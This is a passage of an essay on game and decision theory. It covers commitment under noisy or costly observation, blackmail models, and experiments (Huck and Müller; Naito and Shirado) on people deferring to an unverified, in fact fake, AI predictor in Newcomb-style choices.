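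The same approach can represent blackmail. As in the earlier example of a commitment race, suppose that the demand is 1, the threatened harm costs the victim 100, and carrying it out costs the blackmailer 10. A machine carries out his threats automatically, so they aren't bluffs. He can leave the victim alone, threaten her without looking, or pay 0.1 to predict her first. Each cell gives the victim's payoff and then his:

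| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatens without looking | −1, +1 | −100, −10 |
| Predicts her first | −1, +0.9 | 0, −0.1 |

The bottom row depends on the assumption, in the model of Kovařík and colleagues, that a simulator always makes the best response to what it has learned. A blackmailer who learns that the victim would refuse therefore leaves her alone, because he would lose 10 by threatening her. The model excludes a blackmailer who would punish a known refuser even at a loss to himself, perhaps because he had vowed to, so the model can't be used to determine whether a commitment to refuse would prevail over a commitment to punish. Kovařík and colleagues accept that the assumption limits how widely their results apply.

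The model can show what happens when the blackmailer is free to skip the prediction. If he had to predict every victim, she would do best to refuse, as in the virus case. Because he can skip the prediction, several outcomes are stable:

- He threatens her without looking, and she pays.
- She refuses at least 90% of the time, and he leaves her alone because a prediction would cost as much as he could expect to collect, or more.
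- He predicts her 99% of the time and threatens her without looking 1% of the time, and she refuses 1% of the time.

When he mostly predicts, a victim who pays always loses 1 and one who refuses has a 1% chance of losing 100, so the two policies have the same expected loss. He threatens refusers a hundredth as often as payers, which is the break-even ratio found earlier for these figures. The victim can't treat that ratio as a fixed measure of his skill, because it depends on how often he thinks predicting is worthwhile, so even proof that he can predict her perfectly wouldn't tell her which policy to adopt.

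Punishing another player at a loss to oneself can be rational in a different kind of simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers AI agents that can watch a simulation of their own situation together before they act. The simulated agents may be watching a further simulation, and no agent knows whether it is itself simulated. This is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. Repeated games have equilibria in which players cooperate because they expect retaliation if they don't. They can also have equilibria in which one player accepts a loss to punish another, so joint simulation could support extortion as well as cooperation. Each player would have to agree to take part, which is one reason for optimism.

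### A commitment that others see imperfectly

An agent who commits to an action needs the predictor to notice her commitment. Economists study this in games where a leader moves first and a follower responds to what he sees. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the leader loses her advantage if there is "even a slight amount of noise" in what the follower sees.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example on a computer. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

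| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more from playing C whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. If they move at the same time, both play C and get 4 each. If the leader moves first and the follower sees her move clearly, she can play S, he will match it, and she will get 5.

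Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. There is then no equilibrium in which she always plays S. In such an equilibrium, the follower would be certain that she plays S, so he would dismiss a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader could switch to C without affecting his response, and get 6.

When the leader always plays C, the follower expects C, dismisses any report of S as an error, and plays C. Playing S wouldn't change his move, so she has no reason to do it. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomizing), however small the error rate.

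van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomize. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. The follower can then receive a report of C in two ways:

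- She played S and the signal was wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.01.
- She played C and the signal was right, with probability 0.01 × 0.99.

These are equally likely, and he would gain 1 by matching her in either case, so he is willing to randomize. After a report of S, he always plays S. After a report of C, he plays S about 49% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between her two moves and gives her an expected payoff of 4.99.

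The leader thus recovers nearly all her advantage by breaking her commitment 1% of the time. Those breaches give the follower a reason to take the signal seriously, much as the AI's 7% rate of defection gives Alice a reason to simulate it. Noisier signals require more breaches:

| Accuracy of the signal | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after a report of C | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
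| 100% | Always | Never | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

This equilibrium disappears below 75% accuracy. Turocy finds that it returns at 25% or less, because a signal that is wrong three times out of four is as informative as one that is right that often.

At 99% accuracy, there is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gains almost nothing from moving first. Economists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's proposed selection theory favors the one with nearly full commitment. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compares several ways a population might learn to play the game. Only one always leads to the commitment outcome, and in typical cases the players end up at C in the long run, even when the noise is vanishingly small. *Imperfectly Observable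 Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that with a little noise, almost all games with several leaders and followers have an equilibrium outcome close to one in the noiseless game.

### When looking has a price

The leader faces the same difficulty when the follower can see her move perfectly but must pay to look. If he is certain what she has done, he won't pay even a cent to confirm it, and if he isn't going to look, she has no reason to keep her commitment. The economist Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that even a tiny cost of looking destroys the value of commitment in pure strategies, but that a mixed equilibrium restores it if the cost is low enough. The trust game has this structure, with Bobble as the leader and Alice as the follower who decides whether to look.

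The mixed equilibrium doesn't always exist. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) considers two lobbying groups that compete for a favorable law. One spends first, and the other can pay to find out how much. The first group would need to vary its spending unpredictably to give its rival a reason to look. But it can choose any amount, and exactly one amount is best for any given chance that the rival looks. The first group therefore always spends that amount, so the rival never looks and the first group gains nothing from moving first.

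The result changes if the rival can pay to see how effective the effort was. A long jumper, for instance, might see how far an opponent jumped without knowing how hard the opponent tried. Luck also affects the distance, so watching is useful even if the effort was completely predictable. If watching costs little enough, the opponent keeps the full advantage of jumping first. Similarly, a predictor who is sure of an agent's policy may still want to observe an outcome that depends on both the policy and chance.

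Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, extended the negative result to many standard models of competing firms. They also found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that real followers are never completely certain what a leader has done, because they have some doubt about her rationality, preferences or beliefs. If that doubt matters to a follower's choice, he would give up some of his payoff to observe what she did, so her commitment can have value.

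This seems the right way to treat the fragility results, which are correct but require more certainty about another person than almost anyone has. An agent who commits to one-boxing or to refusing blackmail should worry more about a predictor who is confident he already knows what people like her do.

### Huck and Müller's experiment

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The payoffs had the same structure as in his example. A leader could get 4.80 German marks if her commitment to S worked and 3.20 if both players chose C.

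The main sessions had 120 participants, with 20 pairs at each of three noise levels. They played five rounds, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, the leader put her choice in an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. Depending on the chip, the experimenters wrote either her true choice or the opposite on the outside. The follower read the outside, made a choice, and only then opened the envelope. Because play at 10% noise still seemed to be changing after five rounds, Huck and Müller ran another session with 11 pairs and ten rounds.

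| Chance of a wrong signal | Rounds | Leaders who played S in the first round | Leaders who played S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction was fairly accurate for beginners when the noise was 10%, since most leaders started with C, but it failed as they gained experience. By the last round, commitment was at least as common with noise as without it. Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the noiseless game got bored and tried C for a change, whereas the envelopes kept people interested.

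Leaders learned to commit because followers believed the signals, apparently treating a report of the leader's move as though it were the move. In Bagwell's equilibrium, a follower ignores the signal and always plays C. But in the noisy games, followers who saw a report of S played C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), slightly less often than followers who saw S itself in the noiseless game (10.4%).

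The evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium is weaker. The share of experienced leaders who played S was statistically compatible with it, but signals of C were so rare that Huck and Müller could barely test how followers responded to them. That response distinguishes followers who play the mixed equilibrium from followers who believe every signal.

The result may also depend on the players having only two options. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010), a survey of such experiments, describes the commitment prediction as nearly perfect in two-by-two games. When Güth and colleagues gave each player 20 options and a noisy signal, the results were much like those of experiments without noise, in which leaders seldom got the full advantage of moving first. Having more options seems to have weakened commitment in a way that noise can't explain.

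### Predictors that follow a rule and predictors that choose

Bagwell's argument applies only if the follower can ignore what he sees. Newcomb's predictor can't, because it must leave the box empty whenever it foresees two-boxing, even if it has good reason to suspect a misreading. Kovařík and colleagues make a similar distinction when they treat Newcomb's problem as a variant of their trust game but point out that its predictor usually isn't strategic.

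The difference matters to an agent who can settle her disposition before the predictor reads it. If the reading is 99% accurate and the predictor follows the usual rule, a committed one-boxer expects $990,000 and a committed two-boxer expects $11,000. A small amount of noise costs the one-boxer only a little money, and her commitment remains worthwhile.

Now suppose the predictor can ignore its reading. It wants to fill the opaque box if the agent takes one box and leave it empty if she takes both, and it regards the two mistakes as equally bad. If it were certain that she would take one box, it would fill the opaque box regardless of the reading, and she would do better to take both. In the only pure equilibrium, she takes both boxes, the predictor always leaves the opaque one empty, and she gets $1,000.

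This game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which she takes one box 99% of the time. When the predictor forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty only about once in 980 cases, which is enough to offset the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes. She expects about $999,990, slightly more than she would get from the predictor that follows the rule. The predictor's freedom to ignore its own forecast can cost her nearly everything or gain her a little, depending on which equilibrium they reach.

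The outcome also depends on whether the predictor chooses when to look. In an example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, chance determines whether the follower sees the leader's move, and the leader knows only the probability. With their payoffs, committing is a pure equilibrium if that probability is at least 3/4, and not committing is a pure equilibrium if it is at most 2/3. The leader can't verify whether the follower saw her move, but she doesn't need to break her commitment occasionally to give him a reason to look. A predictor that examines three in four agents by lottery can support a commitment that would fail if it examined them only when it was unsure.

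Bagwell's reasoning implies that a victim's resolve to refuse blackmail may not protect her, because the blackmailer can skip the prediction or ignore it. If he believes that everybody pays, he will take any sign that she is a refuser as a misreading and threaten her anyway, even when the sign is correct.

A few known refusers would be enough to change this. Suppose he reads victims with 99% accuracy, gains 1 from each payer he threatens and loses 10 on each refuser. If a share r of victims would refuse, he correctly reads 0.99r of all victims as refusers and mistakenly reads another 0.01(1 − r) as refusers. He should avoid threatening anyone he reads as a refuser when 10 × 0.99r is greater than 0.01(1 − r), which is true once r exceeds 1 in 991. With 60% accuracy, he needs to believe that at least one victim in 16 would refuse. A victim who would refuse can therefore deter him only if he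 knows that refusers exist, and the less accurately he reads victims, the more refusers there have to be.

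## How people choose when they cannot check the predictor

Huck and Müller told their players exactly how often a signal would be wrong, but people outside a laboratory seldom know a predictor's error rate. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, the current version of their paper on faith in AI, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested what people do without that figure. They ran four studies with 1,305 participants in all, and preregistered each one by filing their plans before collecting any data.

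### An AI that predicted nothing

Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Box A held $1 for certain, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The instructions said that an AI system had already predicted each participant's choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted that the participant would take Box B alone. They did not say how accurate the AI was. In fact, there were no AI predictions. In Study 1 the program always announced a prediction of one-boxing, so one-boxers received $3 and two-boxers received $4.

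Other participants played for the same prizes but learned that a random device had filled Box B. The device is unrelated to the player's choice, so she should take both boxes under either EDT or CDT.

| Study | What determined Box B, according to the instructions | Share who took only Box B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random picker wheel | 26% |
| 1 | An AI, shown as a robot | 41% |
| 2 | A random generator | 15.3% |
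| 2 | An AI, with no contact beforehand | 45% |
| 2 | An AI, after a chat with it | 42% |

Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado found that mentioning an AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number who take one box divided by the number who take two, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people took one box. The pooled figure combines an odds ratio of about 2 in Study 1 with one of a little over 4 in Study 2. Most of the difference comes from the random-device condition, where the share who gave up a dollar for no apparent reason fell from 26% to 15.3%. The share who deferred to the AI hardly changed between the studies.

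The chat in Study 2 was meant to make the AI seem perceptive. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, asked participants about their last expensive purchase, then about luck and regret. It was instructed to make people feel "Understood" and "Predicted", and to end by saying that it knew what they would do next. A fraudulent predictor could hold the same conversation, so the chat doesn't verify the AI's accuracy. It also had no detectable effect on people's choices, since those who chatted were about as likely to take one box as those who only read the words "AI system".

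In Study 3, 303 people read three stories with no money at stake. In one, a company predicts whether the reader would go to interviews elsewhere and uses that prediction to decide whether to offer her a job. After the company has decided, she must choose whether to attend an interview elsewhere. The other stories concerned a mobile data coupon and a choice of freelance tasks. Each participant read one story with an AI predictor, one with human experts, and one with no predictor. Participants chose the equivalent of one-boxing in 26.7% of cases with an AI, 36.6% with human experts, and 10.6% with no predictor. People therefore seem to defer to predictors in general, and in these stories they deferred slightly more to the human ones.

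These stories are weaker evidence than the boxes because they gave readers some idea of how the prediction was made, such as a hiring manager's years of experience. Readers of the job story also learned that the company prefers candidates who don't look elsewhere, which might have led some to decline the other interview out of loyalty or caution, even though the hiring decision was final.

### What the one-boxers lost

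Naito and Shirado report that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. Both figures follow from the share of participants facing an AI in Studies 1 and 2 who took one box, which was 42.9%. If Box B is always full, each of them gets $3 instead of $4, losing a quarter of her earnings, and a quarter of 42.9% is 10.7%. If Box B is always empty, each gets nothing instead of $1 and loses everything. The average loss is 43 cents per participant in both cases.

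This calculation compares the participants with a group in which everyone takes both boxes. Some of them would have taken one box without any AI, as 15.3% to 26% did with a random device, so the AI caused only part of the loss. The calculation also depends on the AI being fake. With a predictor that was right 90% of the time, one-boxers would have earned $2.70 on average and two-boxers $1.30.

A fraud with no track record and no skill at prediction could profit from this behavior. If he left Box B empty every time and told players that an AI had filled it, he would pay out about $57 per 100 players instead of $100.

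### Perceived accuracy and the break-even point

Box B can hold only three times as much as Box A, so by Lewis's formula an EDT agent breaks even when the predictor's accuracy is two-thirds, much higher than the 0.5005 of the original problem.

After choosing, but before seeing what they had won, participants in Study 2 estimated how many times in 100 the AI would predict the choice they had made. The average estimate was 62.1% without the chat and 62.9% with it, compared with about 50% for the random generator. People who knew nothing about the AI's record credited it with some skill, but on average not enough to justify one-boxing even under EDT, since at 62% the expected payoff is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing.

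Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' estimates of the AI's accuracy. (The p-value was 0.08 without the chat, which leaves room for a modest difference, and 0.63 with it.) Even with a lower average estimate, the one-boxers could all have been following EDT if they were a minority who put the accuracy above two-thirds, but their estimates would then have been clearly higher than the two-boxers'. What people said about the AI's accuracy therefore does little to explain who gave up the dollar.

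The question participants answered may be part of the problem, because it asked only about the choice each had made, while EDT also requires an estimate for the other choice. With these prizes, EDT recommends taking one box only if the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers add up to more than 4/3. Two people could both take both boxes and answer 62%, yet differ in whether EDT supports their choice. Suppose one thinks the AI forecasts two-boxing 62% of the time whatever people are going to do. Her accuracies are then 62% and 38%, which add up to 1, so she thinks it has no predictive skill. The other thinks it would be right about one-boxers 80% of the time. Her total is 1.42, so under EDT she should have taken one box.

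Naito and Shirado explain the result by what they call predictive binding. A person must believe that the AI can foresee what she expects to do, and she must treat her eventual choice as carrying out that expectation (internal coherence). When both are strong, she sees only two outcomes, one box with $3 or two boxes with $1 between them.

To test this, they fitted a statistical model in which each person reasons partly like a causal decision theorist and partly like an evidential one. This mixture fitted the choices better than either kind of reasoning alone. The estimated weight on evidential reasoning was 0.68 for people who faced the AI and 0.44 for those who faced the random generator, but the estimates were so imprecise that, under the model, there was only an 82.6% probability that the first weight was truly higher. Some imprecision was inevitable, because both kinds of reasoning lead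 to the same choice for someone who thinks the generator matches her choice half the time, so her choice reveals almost nothing about how she reasons.

Predictive binding is a plausible account of what the one-boxers were thinking. However, the model's estimate of internal coherence comes only from people's choices, so it could reflect other motives. For example, one-boxers were more willing to take risks, and some may simply have liked the gamble. Ignorance of AI seems unlikely to explain one-boxing, because people who knew more about AI took one box more often. Beliefs about free will had no detectable association with the choice.

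### Five rounds with the same forecast

In Study 4, 201 participants made the choice five times and saw the AI's forecast, their own choice and the result after each round. The AI always forecast one-boxing for 100 of them and two-boxing for the other 101. The participants didn't know the forecast was fixed.

One-boxing remained steady in the group whose box was always full. In the group whose box was always empty, one-boxing fell from about half of participants in the first round to 30.6% in the last. That is still twice the 15.3% who took one box with the random generator in Study 2. Naito and Shirado describe one-boxing as persisting after "five consecutive predictive failures".

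This description doesn't fit most of the group. The AI was wrong whenever a participant took one box and right whenever she took both. She had seen four results before her last choice, so even someone who took one box every time had seen four failures, not five. The 30.6% could also include people who had taken both boxes in every earlier round and so had seen only correct predictions. Such a person had some reason to think the AI accurate, and an evidentialist might well have switched to one box. The published percentages don't separate out the people who took one box in every round, so we can't tell from them how many ignored repeated failure. Naito and Shirado do report that people who continued to take one box rated the AI's accuracy above chance.

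Some participants may also have one-boxed in early rounds for an ordinary causal reason. A participant who thought the AI was learning from her could have taken one box to teach it to expect one-boxing, then collected the $3 in later rounds. She would not have had this reason in the last round if she knew it was the last.

As people stopped taking only the empty box, the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, though it made the same forecast every time. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling dynamic. The AI is also a real example of the blanket forecaster. A newcomer who heard only that it had been right 69.3% of the time in the last round might take one box because that figure is above the two-thirds threshold, and she would get nothing.

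### Shafir and Tversky's invented program

Shafir and Tversky (1992) showed participants a record of the predictor's accuracy, which Naito and Shirado did not, but the record was invented. Box A held 20 points and Box B held either 250 or none. According to the record, taking only Box B would earn an average of 0.92 × 250 = 230 points, and taking both boxes would earn 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 65% took only Box B.

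Shafir and Tversky, who published the experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty*, interpreted one-boxing as a failure to think through each possibility. They had found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where many people competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. A one-boxer might likewise take both boxes if she could see inside Box B, whether it was full or empty. Shafir and Tversky called this pattern quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something already settled without believing that they can. An evidentialist could reply, as Ahmed did to Pollock, that seeing the contents changes the problem.

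Neal doubts that these participants faced a true Newcomb problem. The stated accuracy differed between one-boxers (92%) and two-boxers (83%), which he considers a minor flaw. He is more concerned about the stakes and the time. The points at issue were worth around a dollar, so people may have cared about something other than money and may not have thought the program's record worth questioning. The whole session, including dozens of earlier questions, took about 40 minutes, which left little time to deliberate. It is also unclear whether participants had good reason to think the record applied to them in particular.

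Ahmed raised a different doubt, suggesting that participants may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations, which they already knew. In that case, evidential decision theory would also recommend taking both boxes, by the tickle defense. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this.

Most of Neal's complaints also apply to Naito and Shirado's studies, where a dollar was at stake in a 15-minute session. Their participants had no evidence that the AI was accurate, although Neal's definition of the problem requires such evidence. This lack of evidence is the most useful feature of the design for studying how people treat an unverified predictor.

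### How much the presentation matters

The two experiments differ in too many ways besides the record, including the ratio between the prizes, to show that a record, even a false one, raises one-boxing from a little over 40% to 65%. Later work also suggests that small changes in presentation can have larger effects than this.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments with imaginary money, in which a game-show machine had made two million predictions without a mistake. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants gave up $1,000 in the hope that the machine had sent them a million, but only 33.7% of 92 did so in the second. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the machine collected information about players before the show. It also had four comprehension questions instead of two, with the extra questions covering what players would receive if the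 machine was wrong, and its participants came from a different recruitment website. Both experiments excluded more than two-thirds of participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions or attention checks, so the results describe an unusually careful minority.

The paper suggests that the extra questions mattered most, because they reminded players that their choice could not change whether the money was there. Without that reminder, people may assume that two things so strongly correlated must be causally connected. If this is right, a fraudulent predictor might gain more by keeping people from imagining it could be wrong than by inventing a better record. A flawless record of two million predictions persuaded a smaller share of the second group than the words "AI system" alone did in Naito and Shirado's studies, but the prizes differed so much that the comparison is only suggestive.

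The philosopher Dilip Ninan has argued that one-boxers may be following CDT. As *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* explains his view, anyone who faces such a predictor should give some small credence to her choice affecting the contents of the box. With a million dollars at stake, a credence of just over 0.1% is enough for CDT to recommend taking one box. With Naito and Shirado's prizes, the credence would have to be above one-third, so his argument explains one-boxing much better in the game show than with their boxes.

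### Whether people should defer to an unverified predictor

Naito and Shirado's first two studies are good evidence that an unsupported claim to predict people's choices can change those choices. The comparison with random devices rules out that people merely misunderstood the prizes, and the effect appeared in both studies with real money. But the results don't show whether the people who gave up the dollar were right to do so.

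The popularity of one-boxing is a weak argument for EDT. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* points out that the argument needs most people to be one-boxers, that whether they are depends on how the problem is described, and that other theories also recommend one-boxing. Even a stable majority might be mistaken, since people make systematic errors in many other kinds of decision.

The fact that every one-boxer lost a dollar doesn't settle whether one-boxing was reasonable either. They lost it because the AI was fake, which they couldn't have known, and a reasonable choice can turn out badly. Naito and Shirado don't call the behavior irrational, because giving up a sure reward can make sense to someone who thinks that prediction and action are linked. A causal decision theorist would still call it a mistake, whatever the participants believed about the AI. An evidentialist's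 verdict would depend on whether they had good reason to put the AI's accuracy above two-thirds, and it is hard to see what in the instructions could have given them one.

The low stakes limit what these results imply about larger prizes. A dollar is little enough to give up out of curiosity, and people might be more careful with $1,000. The ratio between the prizes matters at least as much. Even if the participants had been sure that any genuine predictor would be perfect, EDT would have recommended taking one box only if their credence that this one was genuine exceeded one-third, so the experiment doesn't test the view that a small credence is enough. If Box B had offered $1,000 against the same $1, an average belief of 62% would have been far more than EDT requires, and an evidentialist who had formed that belief from the words "AI system" alone would have taken one box.

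Nobody in these experiments faced a threat, either. The AI demanded nothing, and the worst outcome for a participant was going home without a bonus. Someone who gives up a dollar in the hope of getting three might still refuse to pay a blackmailer who claimed to have predicted her, out of anger or because she expected him to demand more later. Or fear might make her pay on much weaker evidence of his accuracy. To test this, an experiment would need to have the supposed predictor demand money and show some participants whether it had punished people who refused.
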